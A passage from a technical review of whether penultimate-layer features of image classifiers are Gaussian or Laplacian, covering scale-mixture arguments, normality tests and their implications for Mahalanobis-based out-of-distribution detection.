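Sun and colleagues' main observation is about a different distribution, that of the averages across units. For each of the 2048 units of a ResNet-50, they computed the average and standard deviation over a dataset, then compared the units. On ImageNet, the averages were nearly the same for all units. On iNaturalist, they varied much more, and a few units had very high averages. The unit averages were also skewed to the right on SUN, Places and Textures.

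This finding concerns 2048 averages, one per unit, so it is weak evidence about the shape of any single unit's distribution. Sun and colleagues model OOD features with Gaussians, not a Laplacian. They assume that each unit is a rectified Gaussian around its own centre and that the centres are skewed to the right. They then approximate the overall distribution before rectification by two half-Gaussians of different widths joined at the peak. If the right half is wider, large values are more common than small ones at the same distance from the peak, but the logarithm of the density still falls with the square of the distance.

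Sun and colleagues trace part of the unevenness to batch normalization, which rescales each channel using a mean and variance recorded on the training images. OOD images have different means and variances, so the rescaling no longer evens out the units. When the researchers recomputed the means and variances from a batch of iNaturalist images, the unit averages became nearly constant again. But batch normalization can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained with weight normalization or group normalization instead also had uneven units on OOD images.

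Xu and colleagues compared densities instead of averages. They estimated the density of feature values from histograms, for ImageNet and for each of several OOD datasets, and derived the function that best separates the ID and OOD averages while changing the ID features little. If $r(z)$ is the OOD density at $z$ divided by the ID density, the function is

$$g(z)=z+\lambda\,[1-r(z)],$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The function lowers a value wherever the OOD density is higher than the ID density, and raises it wherever the ID density is higher. With the measured histograms, it lowered both small and large values and raised those in between. OOD images therefore had more features near zero than ImageNet images did, more very large ones, and fewer of moderate size. That is how a heavy-tailed distribution compares with a lighter-tailed one of similar width, but it doesn't identify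 the heavy-tailed one as Laplacian. The estimate is also least reliable at the far right, where few values fall in each bin.

Xu and colleagues note that different units have different distributions, and one of their experiments shows that this matters for OOD detection. On a DenseNet, another convolutional network, clipping each unit at its own percentiles instead of clipping all units at the same two values lowered FPR95 from 56.4% to 47.1% with CIFAR-100 as ID data, and from 19.4% to 17.7% with CIFAR-10.

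### Lower averages on unfamiliar images

OOD images have smaller features on average, even if they make some units spike. In *Exploiting Discrepancy in Feature Statistic for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (AAAI 2024), Guan, Chen and colleagues averaged the 2048 features that a ResNet-50 computes for each image. The averages tended to be higher for ImageNet than for iNaturalist, SUN, Places or Textures.

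Guan and colleagues also give the expected sum of the 2048 features for each dataset. Dividing by 2048 gives an average feature value of 0.42 for ImageNet, 0.31 for iNaturalist, 0.35 for SUN, and 0.37 for both Places and Textures. The ImageNet figure is a plain average over the training images. For the OOD datasets, they calculated the expected value from the same two-sided Gaussian model that Sun and colleagues used, with a skewness taken from a reference graph. They chose a stronger skew than they had observed to get an upper limit. The OOD figures are therefore best treated as rough, and averaging the features directly would have been simpler and more convincing.

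The detection results are firmer evidence. The average feature, used alone as a score, had an AUROC of 87.1% over the four OOD datasets, slightly better than the energy score's 86.2%, and an FPR95 of 44.7% against 58.4%. The ranges for ImageNet and OOD images still overlap a good deal. On Places, a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images also accepts 57% of the OOD images.

There is no reason to expect the same result for a ViT, because layer normalization sets the average of each image's vector to zero before applying the gain and offset. An overall drop in activity therefore does not change the average at that point.

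Guan and colleagues also plotted one randomly chosen unit. A considerable share of its values on ImageNet were higher than its maximum on iNaturalist. A unit that responds to car wheels, for example, would have high values on some ImageNet classes and values close to zero on plants. This can be consistent with the spikes reported by Sun and colleagues, who found very high averages in only a few units, because a unit picked at random will usually not be one of them. The same unit was also skewed to the right on ImageNet. If many units are like that, their skew could explain the long ID tail in the percentiles above, which the unit averages on ImageNet are too similar to produce.

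### Adding noise to familiar images

Mondal and colleagues saw smaller features and spikes appear together when they added Gaussian noise to the ImageNet validation images and passed the results through a ResNet-50. The noise had standard deviations of 25, 50, 100, 150 and 255. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255, a dog is still easy to recognize at the lowest level and almost completely hidden at the highest.

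As the noise increased, the features shrank and concentrated at small values, and their range narrowed. They also became more unstable and showed more large spikes. The highest values were lower than on clean images, so "large" here means large compared with the other features of the noisy images.

Because the photographs stay the same, the change must come from the noise. But the noisy images still show known classes, so they would count as ID under the full-spectrum convention. A new class in a sharp photograph may affect the features differently. Mondal and colleagues consider the noisy images a reasonable stand-in for OOD data because the uneven units resemble those that Sun and colleagues saw on real OOD datasets. Sun and colleagues had also found this pattern with images of pure noise. Neither experiment tests for a Laplacian shape. Mondal and colleagues assumed a Laplacian shape when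 they used the noisy images to study how strongly to regularize their detector, and they found similar results with another heavy-tailed distribution.

### How a lower average and a heavier tail fit together

The average and the tail can move in opposite directions because the average depends mostly on the many ordinary values, while the tail consists of a few extreme ones. Suppose ID features follow a half-Gaussian with mean 0.42, the average for ImageNet, and OOD features follow a half-Laplacian with mean 0.31, the average for iNaturalist. Both distributions then have a standard deviation of about 0.31.

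| | ID: half-Gaussian | OOD: half-Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Share of features below 0.1 | 15% | 28% |
| Share above 1 | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| Share above 2 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Features above 2 per image, out of 2048 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

The OOD features are smaller on average than the ID features but about eleven times as likely to exceed 2. The OOD density is higher below 0.28 and above 1.51, and the ID density is higher in between, which is the pattern that Xu and colleagues found. Differences between units can have a similar effect. If 5% of units average 2 on OOD images, far above the ID level, and the rest average 0.22, the overall average is again 0.31. The pooled histogram then has a heavy tail because it combines unlike units, whatever the shape of each unit's distribution.

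The example shows that the findings are compatible, but it doesn't describe the ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues measured, where 1% of ID features are above 2.25. The upper percentiles of that network's ID features suggest a half-Laplacian distribution instead. If the ID and OOD features were both half-Laplacian, with the same two means as in the example, the ID density would be higher at every value above about 0.36, and features above 2 would be five times as common on ID images as on OOD images. The OOD density then couldn't overtake the ID density at high values, though Xu and colleagues found that it did. For all three results to hold in the same network, the OOD features would need a heavier tail than a Laplacian's.

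## Can mixing Gaussians produce a Laplacian shape?

Yes, a mixture of zero-mean Gaussians is exactly Laplacian if their variances follow an exponential distribution. Statisticians call this kind of mixture, in which only the variance differs, a scale mixture. A histogram that pools values from many units, classes and images is also a scale mixture if those values come from Gaussians that differ only in variance. It can therefore look Laplacian even if no single unit has Laplacian features.

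### From an exponential variance to a Laplacian

Let the variance $V$ be exponential with mean $2b^2$. The density of $z$ is the Gaussian density averaged over all variances:

$$p(z)=\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}\,e^{-z^2/2v}\;\frac{1}{2b^2}\,e^{-v/2b^2}\,dv=\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z|/b}.$$

We can avoid the integral by comparing moment generating functions. The moment generating function of $z$ is the average of $e^{tz}$, and it determines the distribution if it is finite for $t$ near zero. For a Gaussian with variance $V$ it is $e^{t^2V/2}$. For an exponential variable with mean $m$, the average of $e^{sV}$ is $1/(1-ms)$. Setting $s=t^2/2$ and $m=2b^2$ gives

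$$E[e^{tz}]=\frac{1}{1-b^2t^2}.$$

A Laplacian with scale $b$ is an exponential variable with mean $b$ and a random sign, so its moment generating function is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{1-bt}+\frac{1}{1+bt}\right)=\frac{1}{1-b^2t^2},$$

which is the same.

This proof comes from *Representation for the Gauss–Laplace Transmutation*, by Ding and Blitzstein (2015). The earliest direct proof they cite is in *Scale Mixtures of Normal Distributions*, by Andrews and Mallows (1974). Nyquist, Rice and Riordan showed an equivalent result in 1954, that the determinant of a 2×2 matrix of independent standard Gaussians is Laplacian. Once the first row is fixed, the determinant is Gaussian. Its variance is the sum of the squares of the two entries in that row, which is exponentially distributed with mean 2.

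Other distributions of the variance give other peaked, heavy-tailed shapes that could pass for a Laplacian by eye. If $1/V$ follows a gamma distribution, $z$ follows Student's t, whose tails are heavier than a Laplacian's. *Gaussian Approximation of Gaussian Scale Mixtures* gives the logistic distribution as another example. In 1987, West described a family of such mixtures between the Gaussian and the Laplacian, in which the log-density falls with the distance from the center raised to a power between 1 and 2.

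### Kurtosis of a mixture

A zero-mean Gaussian with variance $V$ has second moment $V$ and fourth moment $3V^2$. Averaging both over $V$ gives the kurtosis of the mixture:

$$\text{kurtosis}=3\,\frac{E[V^2]}{E[V]^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the variance is constant and greater than 1 otherwise, so mixing zero-mean Gaussians with different variances raises the kurtosis above 3. If the variance is exponentially distributed, the ratio is 2, which gives the Laplacian's kurtosis of 6.

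If half the units have variance 1 and half have variance 9, the average variance is 5 and the average squared variance is 41. The pooled kurtosis is then $3\times41/25=4.92$, although every unit is exactly Gaussian. About 0.14% of the pooled values lie more than four pooled standard deviations from zero, which is 23 times the Gaussian share but less than half the Laplacian share. Farther out, the mixture falls off like its widest Gaussian, and beyond six standard deviations it has a fiftieth of the Laplacian's mass.

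The formula requires every Gaussian to have the same mean. Mixing Gaussians with different means can lower the kurtosis. For example, an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means of −2 and 2 has a kurtosis of 1.7. For raw ReLU features, the nearest equivalent is a mixture of half-Gaussians that all start at zero. If their variance parameter is exponentially distributed, the mixture is exactly a half-Laplacian.

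### Units with different variances

A ViT could produce the 4.92 example through layer normalization. If the normalized features were Gaussian with variance 1, a learned gain of 1 for half the units and 3 for the rest would give variances of 1 and 9.

Such differences don't affect the Mahalanobis detector, because the covariance matrix includes each unit's variance. If the units are uncorrelated, the detector divides each deviation by that unit's standard deviation. A deviation of 3 is then three standard deviations in a unit with variance 1, but one in a unit with variance 9.

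Mixing Gaussian units produces a full Laplacian only if their variances follow an exponential distribution, which would make the units very unequal. The top tenth of variances would be more than 2.3 times the average and the bottom tenth less than 0.105 times the average. The standard deviations of the most variable tenth of units would therefore be at least 4.7 times those of the least variable tenth.

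In the ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues examined, both the averages and the standard deviations were nearly constant across units on ImageNet, so the long ID tail must come mostly from variation within units. Mixing over units could matter more on OOD images, where the unit averages were uneven. If each unit were half-Gaussian on OOD images, with variance parameters exponentially distributed across units, the pooled histogram would be exactly half-Laplacian. The unit averages would also be skewed to the right, as Sun and colleagues found, but so are many other distributions.

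### Classes with different spreads

A unit can be Gaussian within every class and still have a heavy-tailed histogram over all classes, even after we subtract each class's mean. This happens if the unit varies more in some classes than in others.

A shared covariance matrix doesn't correct for such differences, because it is the average of the class covariance matrices, weighted by class size. Suppose a network has 2048 independent units, each with variance 1 in half the classes (the narrow ones) and variance 9 in the other half (the wide ones). The shared variance is 5, so the computed distances are too large in the wide classes and too small in the narrow ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would reject a tenth of the images in wide classes and practically none in narrow ones. It would also accept an OOD image about three times as far from the mean of a narrow class as that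 class's own images usually are.

Müller and Hein measured how much class variances differ from the shared variance, using the mean squared relative deviation over all directions in feature space. It was 0.26 for a SwinV2 and 0.05 for the ViT-B/16 that came close to the Gaussian assumption. Adding 1 gives the ratio $E[V^2]/E[V]^2$ due to class differences, averaged over directions. If every class were Gaussian, the kurtosis after subtracting class means would therefore be about 3.8 for the SwinV2 and 3.15 for the ViT. Class differences alone would thus raise the SwinV2's kurtosis by only about a quarter of the difference between a Gaussian's 3 and a Laplacian's 6.

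Units that are active for only a few classes are an extreme case. If a unit's activation follows a zero-mean Gaussian in a fraction $p$ of the classes and is near zero in the rest, its kurtosis is $3/p$, or 30 when $p$ is a tenth. If the unit is active in 10 of 1,000 equally common classes, the shared variance is a hundredth of its variance in those 10 classes. An ordinary image from one of them then appears about ten standard deviations from its class mean in that unit.

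In a ResNet, an active unit also has a positive mean. A unit equal to 3 in 100 classes and 0 in the other 900 has a kurtosis of 8.1, close to the half-Laplacian's 9, although it takes only two values. Pooling many such units with different active values would fill the gap between the values and produce a peak near zero with a long right tail. However, few in-distribution features are exactly zero in the ResNet-50 of Sun and colleagues.

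### Images with different feature norms

Suppose instead that each image has its own random scale, which multiplies the deviations of all its units from the class mean:

$$h-\mu_c=\sqrt{V}\,g,$$

where $g$ is a Gaussian vector and $V$ varies from image to image. If $V$ is exponential, every unit is Laplacian within the class. The vector then follows a multivariate Laplace distribution, one of the extensions covered by Kozubowski and Podgórski (2020), in *Gaussian Mixture Representation of the Laplace Distribution Revisited*. The units are not independent, even if they are uncorrelated, because a large value in one unit makes large values of either sign more likely in the others.

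The table below compares this model with two in which the units are independent. Each has one class, 2048 units and the same variance in every unit.

| Model | Spread of the distance from the class mean (standard deviation / average) | Squared distance that accepts 95% of ID images (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian units | 1.6% | 1.05 |
| Independent Laplacian units | 2.5% | 1.08 |
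| Gaussian units with one exponential variance per image | 52% | 3.00 |

The last two models have identical histograms, both for a single unit and for the pool. But the Mahalanobis detector has almost the same threshold for independent Laplacian units as for Gaussian ones, because the deviations of 2048 independent units largely average out. When all units share a scale, their deviations don't average out, and the detector has to accept inputs at three times the average squared distance. So a shared scale is a much bigger problem for this detector than heavy tails in single units.

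The two models also differ in how extreme values are spread across images. Both average about seven values per image beyond four standard deviations. If the units are independent, nearly every image has a few. If they share a scale, a typical image has none, while one image in twenty has at least three times the average variance and about 43 or more extreme values. These images are the 5% of ID images that determine FPR95.

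Giving each class its own covariance matrix wouldn't help, because the scale varies between images of the same class. Dividing each feature vector by its length would remove the scale if it multiplied the whole vector, but in the equation above it multiplies only the deviation from the class mean, so the division removes only part of its effect. Müller and Hein found that feature norms vary far more than the fitted Gaussians predict in most of the networks they examined, which is evidence that mixing over images occurs in practice. They did not test whether the scale is exponential.

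### One shaping function for all units

The table below shows which histograms are heavy-tailed for each source of mixing, after subtracting class means. The pooled histogram is heavy-tailed in all three cases.

| What differs in width | One unit, all classes | One unit, one class | Does a shared covariance matrix correct for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Gaussian | Gaussian | Yes |
| Classes | Heavy-tailed | Gaussian | No |
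| Images | Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed | No |

A detector that applies one shaping function to every unit has no covariance matrix to correct for units with unequal variances. If the detector is fitted to values pooled across units, like that of Mondal and colleagues, a Laplacian may be the right curve even if every unit is Gaussian.

A curve that fits the pooled features can still lead to poor treatment of individual units. In the example with variances 1 and 9, clipping at 3 changes 0.13% of the values in a narrow unit and 16% of those in a wide one. This may be why Xu and colleagues got a lower FPR95 on a DenseNet when they clipped each unit at its own percentiles. Mondal and colleagues used quantiles to set the breakpoints of their 2026 shaping function, partly to relax the assumption that all units share one distribution. Quantiles taken separately for each unit would adjust for differences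 in width between units, but not between classes or images. A scale shared by all units of an image also violates the independence assumption in their derivation.

### Inferring the shape from a pooled histogram

If a pooled histogram is clearly Laplacian, its values don't all come from the same Gaussian. This doesn't show that any single unit is Laplacian, because pooling Gaussian units with different variances can produce the same shape.

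Mondal and colleagues thought MobileNetV2's ID and OOD features both looked Laplacian. Mixing Gaussians could have produced that shape, but it is impossible to tell from their pooled histograms whether it did. The same histograms also can't show whether mixing caused the spike at zero that they saw for ViT-L/16. Units with a gain and offset close to zero would produce such a spike, and so would units that respond to only a few classes.

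Several modest sources of mixing can also combine. If the variance of a value is the product of independent factors for its unit, its class and its image, their ratios $E[V^2]/E[V]^2$ multiply. Three factors that each had a ratio of 1.26, as class does in the SwinV2, would give a kurtosis of 6.0. Two exponentially distributed factors would give 12, which is one way to produce the heavier-than-Laplacian tail that OOD features seem to have in the ResNet-50 results.

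A pooled histogram that looks Gaussian does not prove that the individual units are Gaussian either. A suitable mixture of uniform distributions with different widths is exactly Gaussian, even though uniform distributions have no tails.

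## What do statistical tests of normality find?

Statistical tests usually reject the Gaussian assumption for penultimate-layer features, but a rejection alone doesn't measure how far the features are from Gaussian. A test's p-value is the probability that a sample of the same size from an exact Gaussian would look at least as non-Gaussian as the observed data. With enough images, a departure too small to affect any detector's performance gives a tiny p-value, while a test on few images can miss a large departure. The result also depends on whether researchers test each class separately or all classes together.

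### What the four tests measure

The Shapiro–Wilk test sorts a single unit's values and compares them with those expected from a sorted Gaussian sample of the same size. Its statistic, W, is roughly the squared correlation between the two lists, so W is close to 1 when they match well.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also applies to a single unit. For every number $z$, it compares the share of the unit's values below $z$ with the share of a reference Gaussian below $z$. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

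Mardia's test measures the skewness and kurtosis of the whole feature vector. The skewness captures asymmetry and should be about zero for a Gaussian. The kurtosis is the average of $d^4$, where $d$ is an image's Mahalanobis distance from the mean, and should be about $D(D+2)$ for a Gaussian vector with $D$ units.

The Henze–Zirkler test also applies to the whole vector. It standardizes the vectors and compares their characteristic function, the average of $e^{it^\top y}$ over all standardized vectors $y$, with that of a standard Gaussian. The characteristic function completely determines a distribution, so with enough data the test can detect any departure from normality, including those that leave Mardia's skewness and kurtosis unchanged.

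The table gives the single-unit statistics for familiar distributions, as a guide to judging the size of a departure from normality. The values are for very large samples, and the reference Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the distribution being compared.

| Distribution of the unit | Shapiro–Wilk W | Largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0 |
| Laplacian | 0.963 | 6.2 percentage points |
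| Half-Gaussian | 0.927 | 9.3 percentage points |
| Half-Laplacian | 0.816 | 15.9 percentage points |

A half-Gaussian has light tails, but it looks less Gaussian than a full Laplacian on both measures. A low W is therefore not evidence of heavy tails in features that have passed through a ReLU.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is also a poor measure of differences in the tails. The gap between a Laplacian and a Gaussian is largest about half a standard deviation from the centre. At three standard deviations above the mean, it is only 0.6 percentage points, although tails that far out can affect FPR95 considerably.

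### Testing all classes together

*Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues, 2021) applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to every penultimate-layer unit of four ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3), using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The test rejected normality for every unit in all four networks at a significance level of 0.01.

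These tests come from research on image generators rather than OOD detection. A common score for generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the Inception-v3 features of real and generated images as if both sets were Gaussian. It uses only their means and covariances, so it is zero for a Gaussian and a Laplacian with the same mean and covariance. The Mahalanobis detector has the same limitation, because it describes the ID features only by means and a covariance.

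Rejecting normality for every unit is much less informative than it sounds. With 50,000 values, a gap of 0.73 percentage points is enough for rejection at the 0.01 level. These features are never negative, but if a unit's mean is less than 2.4 standard deviations above zero, the matching Gaussian has at least 0.8% of its mass below zero. That alone is enough to reject normality for that unit. Luzi and colleagues plotted one randomly chosen unit from each network, and all four histograms had a spike near zero.

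Even if the features could be negative, most units would fail a normality test that pools the classes. Suppose a unit is exactly Gaussian within every class, with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 3 in a tenth of the classes and 0 in the rest. Its cumulative distribution over all classes differs from that of a Gaussian with the same mean and variance by up to 6.6 percentage points, nine times the difference needed to reject normality. Yet this unit meets the Mahalanobis detector's assumption exactly, so failing a test on pooled classes is not evidence against that assumption.

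Luzi and colleagues replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the logarithms of the features. They used 10 components for ResNet-18, 15 for Inception-v3 and 40 each for the other two networks. These numbers are compromises between fit and complexity, so they are not estimates of the number of clusters in the data. One would expect a mixture if the classes have different means, but a mixture would also fit classes that are not Gaussian themselves.

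The same images are too few to test normality reliably within each class. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and at that sample size the gap needed to reject normality rises to about 23 percentage points, more than the gap for any distribution in the table above. A test within ImageNet classes needs the larger training set, but a network may fit those images more tightly than new ones.

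### Testing one class at a time

In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) ran a test that matches the detector's assumption more closely. They took a DenseNet's training features at four depths, averaged each feature map over its positions, applied the Shapiro–Wilk test separately for each unit and class, and averaged W over units and classes. The average W was close to 1 at the three earlier depths and lower at the penultimate layer. They concluded that the Gaussian assumption sometimes fails at the penultimate layer.

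Ndiour and colleagues believed the opposite, that the Gaussian model was appropriate only at the penultimate layer and that features deeper inside the network would depart from it more. They inferred this mainly from the softmax argument and from how well detectors worked at different depths, whereas Gomes and colleagues tested the features directly.

The ReLU could explain the drop in W at the penultimate layer. In a standard DenseNet, the outputs at the three earlier depths come from a convolution and can be negative, while the final features pass through a ReLU before averaging. Luzi and colleagues similarly thought that values might be Gaussian before a ReLU, because of the central limit theorem, but are not Gaussian after being rectified and averaged.

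Very different sets of units can also have nearly the same average W. A unit that is 1 in a tenth of a class's images and 0 in the rest has a W of about 0.34. If 5% of units were like this and the other 95% were perfectly Gaussian, the average would be 0.967, compared with 0.963 if every unit were Laplacian. This DenseNet's penultimate layer may well contain such units, because Gomes and colleagues report that most of its 342 units have variances close to zero.

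Gomes and colleagues describe a W close to 1 as a sign that the units, and potentially the whole vector, are "provably Gaussian". But a test that finds no departure from normality doesn't prove that there is none. Even if each unit were Gaussian, the units might not be jointly Gaussian. Gomes and colleagues chose a single-unit test because multivariate tests work poorly in so many dimensions, and they advise caution in interpreting the result.

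A multivariate test may not be computable for the features of a large network. Mardia's test and the Henze–Zirkler test both use the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the 1,280 training images in an ImageNet class are too few for the class covariance matrix of 2,048 units to have an inverse. More images would not always help. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Ndiour and colleagues found that the 512 features of the outermost layer they examined varied in only 85 independent directions, and that 29 directions accounted for 99.5% of the variance. Researchers would have to reduce the dimension before testing, and the result would apply only to the directions they kept.

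### Do the classes share a covariance matrix?

Classes can pass every normality test and still violate the Mahalanobis detector's other assumption, that all classes have the same covariance. Ndiour and colleagues supported their claim that covariances differ with a plot from a network with three penultimate units, but no statistical test. Their detection results give some idea of how much the inequality matters in larger networks. They compared the Mahalanobis detector with one that first reduces the dimension of the features and then fits a separate Gaussian to each class. The table shows AUROC at the outermost layer they examined. LSUN is a collection of scene images.

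| ID data | OOD data | Shared covariance | Separate covariances, reduced dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 96.8% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 92.5% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 73.6% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.6% | 89.4% |

The separate covariances clearly helped in three of the six comparisons, made almost no difference in two and did slightly worse in one. The detectors also differ in dimensionality reduction, so the gains may not all come from dropping the shared covariance. The mixed results still suggest that a violation of the shared-covariance assumption that is visible in a plot does not necessarily hurt detection much.

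### Tiny p-values from small departures

A p-value gives little information about the size of a departure from normality, as a study of a different layer illustrates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) tested the logits of a small network trained on MNIST. The paper calls the logits the penultimate layer, but they are the output of the final linear layer, so the results don't apply to penultimate-layer features.

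The Shapiro–Wilk test, applied to 5,000 values of the correct class's logit for each digit, rejected normality for all ten digits, with p-values below 0.00005. W ranged from 0.983 for the digit 6 to 0.998 for the digit 0, so by this measure the logits for every digit were closer to Gaussian than Laplacian values would be. The next table shows the approximate p-values that the same W would give with fewer values.

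| Number of values | p-value for W = 0.983 | p-value for W = 0.9984 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | above 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.00001 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | below 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.00005 |

With 50 values, a researcher would accept both digits as Gaussian. With 500, one digit would fail the test decisively while the other passed easily, and with 5,000 both would fail.

The p-values probably also exaggerate the evidence against normality, because many of the 5,000 values come from the same images. The network is Bayesian, so its weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Raina and Schmah passed each of 1,000 images through the network 500 times with randomly drawn weights, then chose 5,000 of the resulting 500,000 values at random. That is about five values per image, and values from the same image are likely to be similar. If they were nearly identical, the sample would be equivalent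 to 1,000 independent values, and a W of 0.9984 would give a p-value of about 0.5.

They also applied the Henze–Zirkler test to the ten logits together, using 3,000 random draws of the weights for each image. The test rejected normality for every image, with a statistic that averaged 1.31 and ranged from 1.06 to 2.10. For 3,000 exactly Gaussian ten-dimensional vectors, the statistic would be about 1.00, with a standard deviation below 0.01, so even the lowest value is a clear rejection. The excess over 1 grows roughly in proportion to the number of draws, so one has to divide by that number to measure the size of the departure. These tests also concern how one image's logits vary with the weights, whereas an ordinary classifier has fixed weights and gives an image the same logits every time.

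### Are multivariate tests too strict?

Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, argue that Mardia's test is unsuitable for the features of vision networks. Their method, for networks that learn new classes in stages without keeping images of the old ones, stores a Gaussian for each old class, so it is open to the objection that the features are not Gaussian. They respond that the test's p-values are calibrated for a moderate number of dimensions and independent samples. With many dimensions and large samples, they say, the test rejects normality even when the features depart from it too mildly to affect the methods that use them.

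The features have 64 dimensions, and CIFAR-100, one of the datasets, has 100 test images per class. That is hardly enough to estimate a 64-dimensional covariance matrix, so the usual p-values would be unreliable. It would be better to compare the test statistics with those from the same number of simulated 64-dimensional Gaussian vectors.

The test is also very sensitive. With the 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class and 64 dimensions, Mardia's kurtosis should be about 4,224 for a Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 8. An excess of 1% would therefore be five standard deviations. This could arise if all units shared the same variance within an image, but that variance differed between images with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean.

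Whether this departure is mild depends on the number of dimensions and the task. The table compares the squared Mahalanobis distance thresholds that accept 95% of ID images with and without the 10% variation. Each threshold is shown relative to the average squared distance.

| Number of units | Exactly Gaussian | With 10% variation in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 2048 | 1.05 | 1.17 |

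The threshold barely changes with 64 units, as Xu and Krawczyk would expect, but with 2048 units its margin above the average more than triples, from 5% to 17%. The same variation matters more with 2048 units because their independent deviations largely average out. Müller and Hein found that feature norms vary much more than fitted Gaussians predict, which suggests that variations in real networks can exceed 10%. Their finding is also relevant to the heavy tails of SwinV2 and DeiT3.

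The tasks also differ. Xu and Krawczyk use distances to find the nearest known class, so multiplying an image's distances to all classes by the same factor wouldn't change the answer. An OOD detector compares the smallest distance with a fixed threshold, so the same factor could turn an acceptance into a rejection. Mardia's kurtosis averages the fourth power of the Mahalanobis distance from a class's own mean, which makes it relevant to the Mahalanobis detector, but a verdict of "Gaussian" or "not Gaussian" doesn't show how large the excess is. The percentage excess over the Gaussian value would be more useful than the p-value.

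Xu and Krawczyk checked the Gaussian assumption with t-SNE plots rather than a statistical test. They plotted ten CIFAR-100 classes at four stages of training and drew ellipses at one and two standard deviations around each class. Each class formed roughly one cluster, which its ellipses covered well, so they concluded that the Gaussian assumption was not grossly wrong.

Like the t-SNE plot of Lee and colleagues, these plots are weak evidence about the shape of the feature distribution. t-SNE scales distances separately for each point, so that points in sparse regions have about as many effective neighbours as those in dense ones. An image far from the rest of its class can therefore end up at the edge of the cluster, and a heavy tail can disappear from the plot. t-SNE also has no formula for mapping a 64-dimensional ellipsoid to the plane, so an ellipse in the plot can describe only the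 plotted points.

Even without any distortion, the outer ellipse could not distinguish a Gaussian from the multivariate Laplacian in which all units share an exponentially distributed variance. In two dimensions, an ellipse at two standard deviations contains 86.5% of the Gaussian and 86.0% of the Laplacian. The inner ellipse would be more useful, since it contains 39% of the Gaussian and 56% of the Laplacian, but using that difference would require counting the points, preferably in an ordinary linear projection of the features. The plots do make it less likely that a class consists of several widely separated groups, which t-SNE is good at revealing.

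### Tests on unfamiliar images

None of these studies tests OOD features for normality. Gomes and colleagues come closest by plotting histograms of the first unit in each layer of their DenseNet. Each plot shows the unit's values on TinyImageNet, their OOD dataset, next to its ID values and a Gaussian curve, but they calculated W only for the training data. The other studies examine images of known classes, though Luzi and colleagues warn that new data may not have Gaussian features even if the training data do.

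One version of the detector by Gomes and colleagues treats OOD features as Gaussian, estimating the mean and standard deviation of each unit from 1,000 images in the OOD dataset. Its FPR95 averaged 7.1% over two networks and three ID datasets, compared with 18.9% for the Mahalanobis detector tuned on the same kind of data. The mean and standard deviation of OOD features would help a detector whatever the shape of their distribution, and the Mahalanobis detector used OOD data only to choose its settings, so this result is not evidence that the features are Gaussian.

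A test on a whole OOD dataset would have the same problem as the test on pooled ImageNet classes, because it would mix different kinds of images. If the OOD images have labels, researchers could test within each category instead. For example, Gomes and colleagues used 36,500 Places images in 365 categories, or about 100 per category.

Rejecting the Gaussian would not establish Mondal and colleagues' assumption that OOD features are Laplacian. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works with any fully specified distribution, so researchers could test the features against both a fitted Gaussian and a fitted Laplacian. With tens of thousands of values, the test would probably reject both, and the size of the gap between the data and each distribution would be more informative than either p-value.

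## Does the Mahalanobis detector fail when features are not Gaussian?

The Mahalanobis detector can fail, but heavy tails within each class are not enough to make it fail. It ranks inputs by distance, and many non-Gaussian distributions give the same ranking. It performs worse when feature scale differs between classes or images, and it can also do badly when every class is exactly Gaussian.

### How to compute the score

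The first step is to average the training features of each class, which gives a mean $\mu_c$ for class $c$. The second is to subtract from each training vector $h_i$ the mean of its own class $c(i)$, and to compute one covariance matrix from all $N$ differences:

$$\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\mu_{c(i)})(h_i-\mu_{c(i)})^\top.$$

For a new image with features $h$, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

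$$s(h)=-\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

It accepts the image as ID if $s(h)$ is above a threshold.

Suppose two uncorrelated units have variances 4 and 0.25, and two classes have means (2, 1) and (6, 1). An image with features (3, 2) differs from the first mean by 1 in both units. The first unit adds $1/4=0.25$ to the squared distance and the second adds $1/0.25=4$, which makes 4.25. The squared distance to the second mean is 6.25. The score is the negative of the smaller squared distance, −4.25. Most of that distance comes from the second unit, because the inverse covariance gives the most weight to directions in which ID features vary least.

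### Why heavy tails need not change the ranking

Suppose the density of each class depends on $h$ only through the squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean, and falls as that distance grows:

$$p(h\mid c)=f\big((h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)\big),\qquad f\text{ decreasing}.$$

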